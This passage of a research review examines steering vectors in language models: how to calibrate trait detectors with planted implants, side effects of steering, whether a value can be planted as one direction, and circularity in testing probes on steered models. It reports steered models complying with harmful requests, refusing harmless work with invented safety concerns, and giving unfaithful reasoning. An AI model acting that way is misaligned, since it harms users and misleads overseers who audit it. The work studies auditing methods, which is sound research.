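The isotropic vectors, which are almost perpendicular to the original, had 27% of its effect on average. If effects were proportional to the vector, random directions would average zero, since each is as likely as its opposite. A disturbance of this size must therefore tend to raise the score whatever its direction. At a cosine of 0.3 the effect is 73% of the original, and increasing the cosine to 1 adds only 27 percentage points.

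Direction matters, since the exact opposite of the original vector lowered the score by 3.90. But many directions produce most of the effect, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one the experimenter planted. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Adding a small steering vector v changes the output in proportion to Jv, where J is a table of how sensitive each output score is to each number in the activation. If a vector w has no effect (Jw = 0), then v and v + w produce the same output. In the earlier yes-or-no example, adding (0.2, 0.2) changed nothing, so (0.2, −0.2) and (0.4, 0) have the same effect even though they point in different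 directions.

Their experiments support a weaker claim, that two steering vectors can give a model nearly the same trait score but different outputs. Across two models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed the classifier's trait scores. However, a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the scores of possible next words. For sentiment in the Qwen model, it changed them by 62.8, almost as much as the 67.6 from steering.

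### Calibrating a test with known implants

A negative result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the test is too weak to find it. To distinguish these, Luo and colleagues built a ladder of implants, which are vectors with a known degree of alignment with the behaviour. They measured the gradient, mixed it with a random perpendicular direction, and scaled the mixture to the usual disturbance. With ĝ and n̂ as the gradient and the random direction, each scaled to length 1, the implant points along

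tĝ + √(1 − t²) n̂

The number t is the exact cosine between the implant and the gradient. Even at t = 0.20, the largest value, 96% of the implant's squared length comes from the random direction. The average effect was 1.70 at t = 0.02, 2.50 at 0.05, 3.42 at 0.10, 3.94 at 0.15 and 4.27 at 0.20, so increasing t tenfold multiplied the effect by only about 2.5.

An implant counted as detected if at least three of its four random versions beat the 95th percentile of all three kinds of comparison vector. Only the implants with a cosine of 0.20 with the gradient passed. The original anti-sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.154, in the range where the test missed implants with large effects. The test missed them mainly because of the comparison with sign-randomized vectors. Against isotropic vectors alone, even the main audit's stricter rule would detect an implant with a cosine somewhere between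 0.05 and 0.07.

The ladder covers only the average effect. SteerCheck also has a requirement for the questions on which steering works worst, and the anti-sycophancy vector failed it against all three kinds of comparison vector. This failure is hard to interpret because nobody has calibrated that requirement. A vector can meet it, though: one that makes a model continue English text in French met every SteerCheck requirement in both models tested.

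The same procedure would work for a value detector. If an experimenter knows the weakest planted trait that the detector picks up, they can say how strong a trait of that kind it would have noticed in another model where it found nothing. Without knowing this, the experimenter learns very little when the detector finds no trait.

### Truthfulness or opposition?

Even if the effect is real and specific, the experimenter still has to work out which trait the vector added. A vector against sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong, but a vector that makes the model contradict everyone would also do this.

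Luo and colleagues separated the two with a mirrored test. For each of 64 science facts, the user was wrong about the fact in one prompt and right in the other. They ran Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model's preference in two ways, between complete responses and between correct and incorrect continuations. Steering raised all four scores when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on such a vector would normally report.

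When the user was right, three of the four scores fell. DeepSeek's score on complete responses rose by 0.31 when the user was wrong and fell by 0.29 when the user was right. Qwen's score on continuations rose by 0.16 and fell by 0.13 in the same conditions. These similar gains and losses suggest that the vectors made the models more likely to oppose the user, not more truthful. Luo and colleagues note that in their construction set the favoured answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", which may have contributed to this effect.

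The exception was Qwen's score on complete responses, which improved when users were wrong and did not get worse when they were right. But Qwen's choices did not improve. When users were wrong, it chose correctly for 51 of the 64 facts before steering and 50 afterwards, and when they were right, it chose correctly for 63 both times.

Human ratings of short written answers gave a different result again. When users were wrong, the DeepSeek vector raised the share of answers giving the correct fact by 17 percentage points, and it did not make answers worse when users were right. The Qwen vector made no clear difference. So the DeepSeek vector looks like opposition when judged by the model's preferences, but like factual correction when judged by its writing.

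### Meaning or answer letter?

Contrast sets often consist of multiple-choice questions, and the resulting vector may capture the answer format. Gao and colleagues tested this with questions about whether a behaviour is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in its context. For instance, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef.

When A stands for "taboo" and C for "expected", a vector from "taboo" to "expected" raises the model's preference for C over A. The vector may change how the model rates the behaviour, or it may just make the letter C more likely. To test this, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters, for example to A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The model should now favour A over B if the vector encodes the meaning, but still favour C over A if it encodes the letters.

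Averaged over four models and three pairs of labels, the vectors raised the intended preference by 4.63 under the original lettering. Under the reassignment just described, the preference for the original letters still rose by 3.00, while the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. The preference followed the letters more than the meaning under all five reassignments. Further tests with reordered options and other symbols, such as X, Y and Z, showed that the effect depended more on the symbol's place in its sequence (C, Z and 3 are all third) than on its position on the page.

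Gao and colleagues traced the problem to where they read the activations, which was just before the answer and after the lettered options. When they instead read them at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. This complicates the advice from Ye and colleagues to read activations just before the behaviour appears, because in a multiple-choice prompt the model is also preparing to output a letter at that point. Removing the part of the vector that carries the letters is not enough, since the remainder did not follow the meaning any better.

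The result has exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letters. In a separate experiment on whether actions are bad, OK or good, the models did so under every reassignment. That experiment mostly steered layers nearer the middle of the models, where the first set of vectors also followed meaning more than letters, so the difference may come from the layer rather than the task.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem. The task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it ("entailment"), and when the models fail on contradictions, they almost always answer "entailment". The difference between successes and failures is therefore nearly the same as the difference between the two labels, and a vector built from it may override the answer without improving the reasoning. A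 value vector built from a questionnaire could have either flaw. It might make a model choose "strongly agree" without changing anything we would call a value.

Free-form behaviour avoids the problem of answer letters, but a vector's name can still misdescribe its effect. Yap built vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. All five mainly moved the model along a single scale, from consulting the user to acting alone. Adding the "deference" vector made the model ask the user for help less often, the opposite of what its name suggests.

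### Traits planted by accident

A correctly named vector can also plant other traits. Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour that they could reliably change and had a judge model score the answers on all 67 behaviours. The average vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007. Random vectors had a sizeable effect in SteerCheck, but there Luo and colleagues measured preferences between fixed answers, which may shift without changing what a model writes.

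One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help are at one end of it, and brevity is at the other. A vector meant to plant initiative may therefore also plant long-windedness, and a detector could succeed by detecting the long answers.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, focus on side effects that matter for safety. They steered three models with five methods to reduce refusals, hallucination or bias, and checked for changes on 18 datasets. Reasoning hardly changed. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, changed the most, with scores worsening by up to 76%. Unintended changes in social behaviours averaged more than 10 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5 in the other two models.

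Reducing hallucination also shifted the models' political views, by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Gemma-2-2B moved left and Llama moved right, so an experimenter can't assume that side effects found in one model will be the same in another. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. But the two most effective methods for suppressing refusals remove a direction, so these results are weaker evidence about planting a trait by adding one.

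Persona vectors have similar side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* concludes that these vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. In its experiments, the side effects mostly made models safer, except when Llama was steered for sycophancy.

These effects make a detector's answers hard to score. Suppose an experimenter steers a model to hallucinate less and a detector reports a political slant. If the answer key lists only the planted trait, this report counts as a false alarm, even though the slant might be real. The experimenter should therefore measure many traits in both the steered model and the unsteered control, and add any others that changed to the key.

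Comparing vectors is a poor substitute for those measurements. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't capture cases where two traits affect each other differently. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A method that also models how later layers transform the vector did better. It correctly predicted the direction of 68–78% of major side effects without steering the model, which could help an experimenter decide which traits to measure first.

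### The value the model holds

An experimenter could know every behaviour that steering changed and still not know what the model values. A model steered toward flattery might praise a bad poem because it is trying to please the user, because the vector makes it judge the poem more favourably, or because it is writing as a flattering character. The vector, the shift and the praise could be the same in all three cases, but we would say only in the first case that the model values pleasing people.

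An experimenter who writes "this model values pleasing the user" in the answer key is defining the steered model as having that value. That is enough to test whether a method can find a planted direction. To draw conclusions about values, the experimenter must also assume that adding a single vector can create one.

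## Can a value be planted as a single direction?

The simplest way to define a planted value is as the steering vector itself. Under this definition, a model values kindness if an experimenter is adding a kindness vector to its activations, and values it more when the steering strength is higher. The answer key is then always right, because nothing the model does could contradict it. But this definition may not match what people mean by a value.

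### What people usually mean by a value

When we say that a nurse values kindness, we usually mean that she has a disposition that guides her choices in situations as different as comforting a patient and sharing out the holiday shifts. She weighs kindness against other things she values, so she might soften bad news but not hide it. The disposition shows in what she does as well as in what she says about herself, and it responds to reasons. If she learns that her reassurances are keeping a patient from seeking treatment, she will look for a different way to be kind.

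Suppose we steer three models toward kindness. The first praises kindness in every answer and describes itself as kind, but makes the same decisions as before. The second describes itself as usual, but picks the kinder action when it has to choose between two. The third receives so much of a kindness vector that it can only write fragments such as "warm warm gentle the".

The definition implies that all three models value kindness and that the third values it most. But only the second, which chooses kindly, has much claim to valuing it. Most people would say that the first is at best a hypocrite and that the third has no values at all, because it no longer makes choices.

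An experimenter could repair the definition by counting a direction as a value only if steering along it changes the model's choices in the right way and leaves the model coherent. This condition excludes the two bad cases, but the experimenter would have to measure whether it holds, which gives up the main attraction of steering. Experiments would also be needed to find out whether any single direction can meet the condition.

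### One direction that controls many choices

The strongest evidence in favour comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026). In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, they repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday chat requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They used the choices to compute a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of the user's message, and used the probe's weights as a "preference vector".

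On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities, and 0.83 when Gilg and colleagues left the task's whole topic out of the training data. The probe might have been detecting features of tasks that the model happens to like, so they also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese closely tracked the model's choices (a correlation of 0.95).

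A harder test set two preferences against each other. For example, the prompt might describe the model as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, and the task would be a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't determine how much the model should like this task, but changes in the probe's score still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The probe seems to measure something close to the model's overall evaluation of the task, with both preferences taken into account.

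To test whether the direction also controls choices, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At a strength of 0.06 times the average length of an activation, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced that to about 1%. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other was not, and a random direction had no effect. Steering only one of the two tasks shifted Gemma's choices about half as much.

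The same vector worked when the model was playing a character. Gilg and colleagues computed it without any persona prompt, then tested it with six that they wrote, including a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, a slacker who avoids effort, and an evil character who enjoys suffering. On average, steering moved the share of choices going to the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. They settled on the range of steering strengths after seeing some of the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but the effect is too large to depend on that choice.

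### A scale for liking things

A single direction can therefore shift choices across very different tasks and characters, which is one thing we expect of a value. But in these experiments, the experimenter decides which task to apply the steering to.

Suppose a model gives a utility of 3 to consoling a stranger and 5 to solving a puzzle. Adding 2 to the first and subtracting 2 from the second gives 5 and 3, so the model now consoles the stranger. Adding 2 to both gives 5 and 7, so the model still chooses the puzzle. The experimenter could have used the same vector to make the puzzle more attractive, or to make the model prefer a cruel task to both, so the switch to consoling the stranger doesn't show that the vector represents kindness.

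In this simple picture, position along the preference vector represents how much the model likes something. A value such as kindness would be whatever makes the model rate kind actions in particular highly. A fixed vector is the same for kind and unkind actions, so it can't directly favor the kind ones. It could still plant kindness indirectly if later layers responded to it by evaluating actions differently, but the value would then depend on those layers as much as on the vector.

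Adding the preference vector at every token mostly made Gemma act as if it liked every task more. With no persona prompt, Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests before steering and with 65% of them at a strength of 0.05. With the sign reversed, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. But at the positive strength, Gemma also turned down some work as beneath it, which a general increase in liking doesn't explain.

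The third model from the thought experiment also appeared in practice. A judge model rated at most 4% of answers incoherent at steering strengths up to 0.05, but 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. Yet by the definition, the model at 0.10 has twice as much of the planted value as the model at 0.05.

### The same vector under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma on open-ended questions, with and without the evil persona prompt. With the prompt, steering at a strength of 0.03 raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. Without the prompt, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength they tried. In one example, when asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model declined to play the evil character and recommended empathy and growth, while the steered model spoke fondly of betrayal and screams.

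This is a counterexample to the definition because the same vector makes one model more cruel but not another. We therefore can't tell which value a model has from the vector alone.

This may be because the direction records what is good from the point of view of the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and gave the model a reply that fulfilled the request. By default, the probe scored the harmful version 4.52 points lower than the harmless one. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful version 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text encoder, which received the same words, did not show this reversal. However, the reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the reply. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank but did not change sign.

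Another explanation is that the vector makes the model obey its persona prompt more closely. This would explain the evil answers, but not the choices between tasks. The evil persona chose a harmless task over a harmful one when the vector steered it towards the harmless task, even though its prompt called for the opposite.

### Moving a choice and producing it

Steering along a direction can change a model's choice even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to make it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. When they removed a random direction instead, it made the same choice in only 75–96%. Gemma's preferences apparently depend on many directions and don't require this one.

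The result also varies between models. In Qwen-3.5-122B the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering along its direction moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues suggest the cause may be Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some of the network's components.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction for personality and other psychological measures. They computed directions for 16 such measures and compared the similarities between the directions with the correlations between the measures in people. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.66 in the instruction-tuned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.13 in the base version. Yet Hsu and colleagues found that base and instruction-tuned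 models can differ this sharply while giving comparable answers to questionnaires. A model can apparently behave as if it had a trait without having the direction researchers expect.

### Saying and doing come apart

People expect a value to show in both words and actions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether one vector can change both. They steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward risk-taking, using vectors produced by nine methods.

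Two games measured behaviour. In one, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are losing cards and says in advance how many cards it would turn over. Each winning card earns points, and a losing card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the other, the model says how many times it would pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but bursts at an unknown point. Two questionnaires measured how the model describes itself. One covers 30 risky activities, and the other is a general personality questionnaire that never mentions risk.

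Some of the vectors came from descriptions of a person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure". Others came from instructions for the game, such as turning over as many cards as possible. The rest came from the model's own choices, by contrasting its activations in rounds where it would turn over many cards with those in rounds where it would turn over few.

The table gives the median effect of each kind, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as clear if it was above 3.5.

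| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risky activities), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |

Vectors built from descriptions and profiles, including those made with the persona-vector recipe, clearly changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and game, but clearly changed behaviour in none. The models talked like risk-takers but played as before. Increasing the steering strength did not help. Giving the model the same descriptions as prompts produced a similar pattern, so the problem is not specific to steering.

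By contrast, the vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but hardly changed what the models said about themselves. A vector from one game also had only 7% of its effect in the other. These vectors may not plant a taste for risk. A model presumably turns over more cards when there are fewer losing cards or larger gains, so the vector might make a round look safer without making the model more willing to take risks.

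Game instructions changed both behaviour and self-report, so they seemed to be the exception. But they also mention quantities, as in "as many cards as possible". After Kocielnik and colleagues removed number cues and other surface features from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

A defender of the definition could reply that this standard is too strict, because risk-taking may not be a single disposition in people either. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which different risk questionnaires agreed with each other, but games of risk agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with other games. Risk-taking would then be a poor example of a value, but an experimenter who planted "risk-taking" with a vector would still have the wrong answer key.

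### Adding the missing parts

The defender has another option. The sum of two vectors is also a single vector, so an experimenter can combine one that changes behaviour with one that changes self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues used mixtures of the form

(1 − β)B + βS

where B is a behaviour vector, S is a self-report vector, both have length 1, and β is between 0.3 and 0.7. They then rescaled the mixture to length 1. It moved words and actions in the same direction 91% of the time, so one direction can make a model both act like a risk-taker and describe itself as one.

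However, nothing in the model seems to make the two parts change together. When Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted S instead of adding it, words and actions moved in opposite directions 69–89% of the time, depending on the model. They could make a model gamble while describing itself as cautious almost as easily as they could make its words and actions agree.

Combining vectors also becomes harder as the list of situations grows. Since a behaviour vector for one game barely carried over to the other, the experimenter might need a separate part for each kind of decision. If a vector of length 1 consists of n equal, perpendicular parts, each part has a length of 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.2 for 25. The experimenter must accept a weaker effect on each decision or increase the total strength, which eventually makes the model incoherent. Even if this worked, the result would be a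 collection of habits, and there would be no reason to expect the right behaviour in a situation the experimenter had not included.

### Knowing when to disagree

Some values call for different behaviour in different situations. An honest adviser reassures a person whose plan is sound and challenges one whose plan is reckless. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied this using personal problems that people posted online. A judge model marked 642 situations in which a good reply would push back and 605 in which it would not need to. A reply counted as pushback only if it made a central challenge without contempt.

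Olmo-3-7B-Instruct pushed back in 16% of the situations that called for it and 1% of those that did not. Steering it away from sycophancy raised the 16% only to 20%. Kumar and colleagues explain the small increase by separating how comforting a reply is from whether it helps people face their situation and decide for themselves. Someone who plans to lend their savings to an unreliable friend could hear "What happens if he can't pay you back?" or "Only an idiot would do that." Both are less sycophantic than agreeing, but only the question is likely to help.

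A vector built from examples of constructive pushback did better. At three increasing strengths, the model pushed back in 23%, 28% and 39% of the situations that called for it. At the highest strength, it also pushed back in 5% of the situations that didn't call for it. Kumar and colleagues call these results exploratory because they computed the vector from the replies of models they had trained to give better advice, and tested it partly on the same situations.

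Olmo usually failed to push back even when its activations indicated that the situation called for it. A probe on its activations from before it began to reply could distinguish situations that called for pushback from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Among the situations that called for pushback and that the probe flagged, the model pushed back in only 19%.

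Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried steering only when a probe indicated that pushback was warranted. They tested both methods on the half of the situations that they had not used to build the vector. Constant steering produced pushback in 38% of the situations that called for it and 7% of those that did not, compared with 31% and 3% when they steered using the probe. The probe made the model more selective, but the planted trait now consisted of a direction and a rule for when to apply it, and the rule made many of the distinctions that we would expect good judgement to make.

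### Traits that resist or collapse

In their audit of persona vectors, Zeng and colleagues also found some traits that the standard recipe could not plant. For "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the recipe needs. In six other combinations of trait and model, the trait was weak to begin with and steering gave no usable effect.

Zeng and colleagues then computed an evil vector from a version of gpt-oss that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and added it to the original model. The average evil score reached 62 out of 100 at the best setting, though scores varied widely between answers. In some answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward something harmful, and then changed course. It was responding to reasons, but these came from its earlier training and worked against the planted trait.

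Values also have to coexist. A person who values honesty and kindness may phrase a criticism gently, and doesn't lose both values when they conflict. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, steered traits weakened each other in 40 of the 120 pairs where neither trait was strong before steering, and in none of the pairs where at least one was.

The collapses included pairs that seem compatible, such as anger and evil, so conflict between values may not explain them all. The vectors in the pairs that collapsed were also slightly more similar than average, with a mean cosine of 0.24. Adding two equally long vectors at that angle gives one about 1.6 times as long as either, so the combined push may have been too large. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the sum would be about 1.5 times as long in the pairs that combined well. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the pairs with random vectors,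 which would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of conflict.

### One name, several directions

A trait's name may not correspond to a single direction, even when steering works. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) labelled evil text from a base model by four motives that the psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished: people may do harm as a means to an end, out of wounded pride, to serve an ideal, or for pleasure. These motives lead to different choices. For example, a sadist has a reason to hurt someone who hands over their money, while a thief who wants only the money has none.

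Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed a separate vector for "evil" from each of three kinds of text: character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each vector made the model's output more evil, usually on the other kinds of text too, but each brought out different aspects of the trait. Either the value is the vector and the steered models have three different values with the same name, or they all have the value "evil" and it can't be identical to any one of the vectors.

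### Which traits come closest?

Exaggerated styles are the easiest traits to plant as a direction, though we wouldn't normally call them values. Steering toward hyperbole raised its average score by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase for any trait in each model. A style can appear in every sentence, which suits a vector that the experimenter adds at every token.

Among traits that involve choices, the closest match to a value is a liking for whichever option the experimenter marks. In Gemma, one direction controlled this liking almost completely, across many tasks and characters. But it isn't a particular value, because the experimenter, the task and the persona determine what the model likes. Risk-taking in a single game comes next. One direction changed it in all four models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, but the effect hardly carried over to a second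 game, so it looks more like a habit than a value.

Broad values are the poorest match for a single direction. General risk-taking split into words and actions, and constructive honesty needed a rule for when to apply it. "Ethical" was already strong in both of the models that Zeng and colleagues audited, so steering could add little. Kindness is probably a poor match too, because it sometimes means comforting a person and sometimes telling them they are wrong.

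An experimenter can still use these vectors, but should record only the measured behavior in the answer key, such as "turns over more cards in this game." The evidence can support "values risk" only if the model also takes more risks in other situations and describes itself as valuing risk.

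## When is it circular to test a detector on a steered trait?

Suppose a researcher builds a flattery probe from a contrast set, then plants flattery in a model with a steering vector from the same contrast set. The probe separates the steered model's activations from the unsteered model's almost perfectly. One can argue that this result was inevitable:

1. The planted trait is, by definition, the direction v that the experimenter adds.
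2. The detector scores each activation by how far it lies along some direction w.
3. Both directions come from the same kind of contrast, so w resembles v.
4. The detector therefore succeeds because w resembles v, and it would succeed even if neither direction had anything to do with flattery.

Other fields have names for this mistake. In an inverse problem, a researcher infers causes from measurements, as in medical imaging. Using the same mathematical model to produce artificial measurements and then to interpret them is an "inverse crime". Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warn that the practice leads to "trivial inversion". Statisticians speak of circular analysis or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to characterise the variables and then to draw inferences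 from them.

Researchers often use one vector both to detect a trait and to steer toward it. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compute a difference of means w, detect a concept with the score h·w, and steer toward it with h + αw. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds one vector from 16 pairs of prompts and uses it both to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test and to steer the model. Neither paper's test is circular, because both evaluate the detector on separate labelled prompts. A test becomes circular when the detector has to find activations that were steered with the same vector.

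### What injection does to a probe's score

A linear probe with weights w gives an activation h the score w·h. After steering, the score is

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

If the probe reads the layer where the experimenter adds the vector, its score rises by α(w·v) whether the model then flatters the user, insults them or writes nonsense.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a probe separates two groups. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen example with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

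Suppose that w and v both have length 1, so that w·v is their cosine, and that the unsteered scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Steering shifts this distribution without changing its width. The difference between a random steered score and a random unsteered one then has a mean of α(w·v) and a standard deviation of √2, which gives

AUROC = Φ(α(w·v) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table shows the result at a strength of 8.

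| Probe direction | Cosine with v | Rise in score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to v | 0.9 | 7.2 | above 0.999 |
| Loosely related to v | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.955 |
| Typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.54 |

The last cosine is 1/√4,096, the typical size for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. (Half of all random directions point slightly away from v, and these typically have an AUROC of 0.46.) The middle row is more worrying, because a probe with a cosine of 0.3 has an AUROC that would normally count as good, even though 91% of its squared length is in directions orthogonal to v.

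This also makes a random direction too easy a control. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. The cosines between pairs averaged only 0.032, but their standard deviation was 0.281, about 20 times what random directions would give. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about one pair in six has a cosine above 0.31. Under the assumptions of our example, a cosine of 0.31 is enough for an AUROC of 0.96, so a probe for an unrelated concept could easily "detect" planted flattery.

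A probe for a rival trait, built the same way, is a better control. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applies this idea to steering vectors. It builds vectors for two ethical frameworks from the same data, using instructions that differ only in the framework they name, and scores every response for both frameworks. Any effect of simply giving the model an instruction should be the same for both vectors, so comparing them should cancel it out, while comparing either one with a random vector would not. To test a detector this way, an experimenter would plant flattery and check whether the flattery probe has a clearly higher AUROC than, say, a cheerfulness probe.

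Cosines can also mislead when the probe's scores have a different spread. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length. The weights turn an activation into a score, while the steering vector shifts the activation. Suppose we record the first number of every activation in units ten times smaller. The first entry of the steering vector becomes ten times larger and the first weight of the probe ten times smaller, so w·v stays the same, but the cosine may change a lot. To predict the outcome of a detection test, an experimenter should therefore divide α(w·v) by the standard deviation of the probe's scores.

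### Training a separate probe on the same data

Training a probe, instead of reusing the steering vector, does not avoid the problem if both come from the same contrast set. A linear discriminant, one of the standard linear classifiers, has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹v

where v is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in an activation vary, separately and together, within each class. Multiplying by its inverse Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for other reasons. The probe's response to the planted vector is proportional to

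w·v = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

This is always positive, because multiplying the inverse of a covariance matrix on both sides by any nonzero vector gives a positive number.

In the flattery example, v is (2, 1, 2). Suppose the three numbers vary independently within each class, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. Dividing each entry of v by its variance gives w = (0.5, 1, 2), so w·v is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The probe's scores have a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45. Adding v once therefore raises the score by 6, or about 2.45 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.958.

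The average flattering answer in the contrast set also scores exactly 6 points above the average plain one, because v is the difference between the two averages. So if activations vary as much on the test prompts as in the contrast set, testing on the steered model only reproduces the AUROC the probe already had on its training data. At a strength of 2, the AUROC rises to 0.9997, although the probe is no better.

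Logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, has no such formula, but w·v is still positive. At zero weights, the training loss falls fastest in the direction of v. Because the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl), any weights that fit the training data better than zero weights must have a positive dot product with v.

### How well do the premises hold?

An experimenter can reject the first premise by defining the trait as a measured change in behaviour, which also makes the answer key more meaningful. But the probe's response is still α(w·v). To find out whether the probe is responding to the vector or the behaviour, the experimenter needs cases where the vector is present and the behaviour is absent.

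Yap's autonomy vector can be used to test for this circularity, because it had a measurable effect only when Yap added it to the prompt tokens as well as the generated ones. In both cases, the vector would directly add the same amount to the score of a linear probe that reads the generated tokens at the steered layer. A detector that responds equally in both cases is detecting the vector. If it responds only when the model's behaviour changes, circularity does not explain its success.

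The second premise, that the detector looks for a direction, is false of many methods, but more complicated detectors can have the same problem. If a detector's score f(h) changes smoothly, a small push along v changes it by about α(v·∇f), where the gradient ∇f is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The gradient takes the place of w, and it tends to point along v if the detector learned from the same contrast.

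A detector may also learn to recognise steering itself. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) steered the attention-layer outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in random directions while keeping their norm constant. Linear probes could still distinguish steered from unsteered outputs very well, except near the last few layers. Anyone who trains a detector on steered and unsteered examples should therefore also test it on a model steered with an irrelevant vector.

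Whether two directions come from "the same kind of contrast" is a matter of degree, and two directions named for the same trait can come from quite different contrasts. Published findings disagree about whether evaluation awareness increases or decreases with model size. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reproduced both results within a single design by changing only the contrast prompts. Two researchers who independently build "evaluation awareness" vectors may therefore get quite different directions, and a detector built from one could fail to find the other.

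The best reply to the argument is to accept all three premises and question the conclusion. If v is the direction along which the model represents flattery, then a detector that finds v has found flattery, and w should resemble v. I think this reply is correct, but it needs independent evidence about v, such as a high AUROC on flattering answers that the model wrote without steering. That evidence would also validate the detector directly, so testing it on the steered model would add little.

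The evidence also has to come from natural cases, since artificial ones can be too easy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. In all seven models, probes recognised unfaithful reasoning produced by instructions, but they did not transfer to either of two kinds of annotated natural cases. Probes trained on unfaithful reasoning produced by misleading hints, which was messier, did transfer in some settings.

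### Grades of overlap

The more a detector has in common with the planted vector, the less a pass can show.

| What the detector shares with the plant | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector | The code works, and the push exceeds the normal spread of scores | A bug, or too weak a push |
| The same data, with a separately trained probe | Little more than with the same vector | A bug, too weak a push, or scores with an unusually wide spread |
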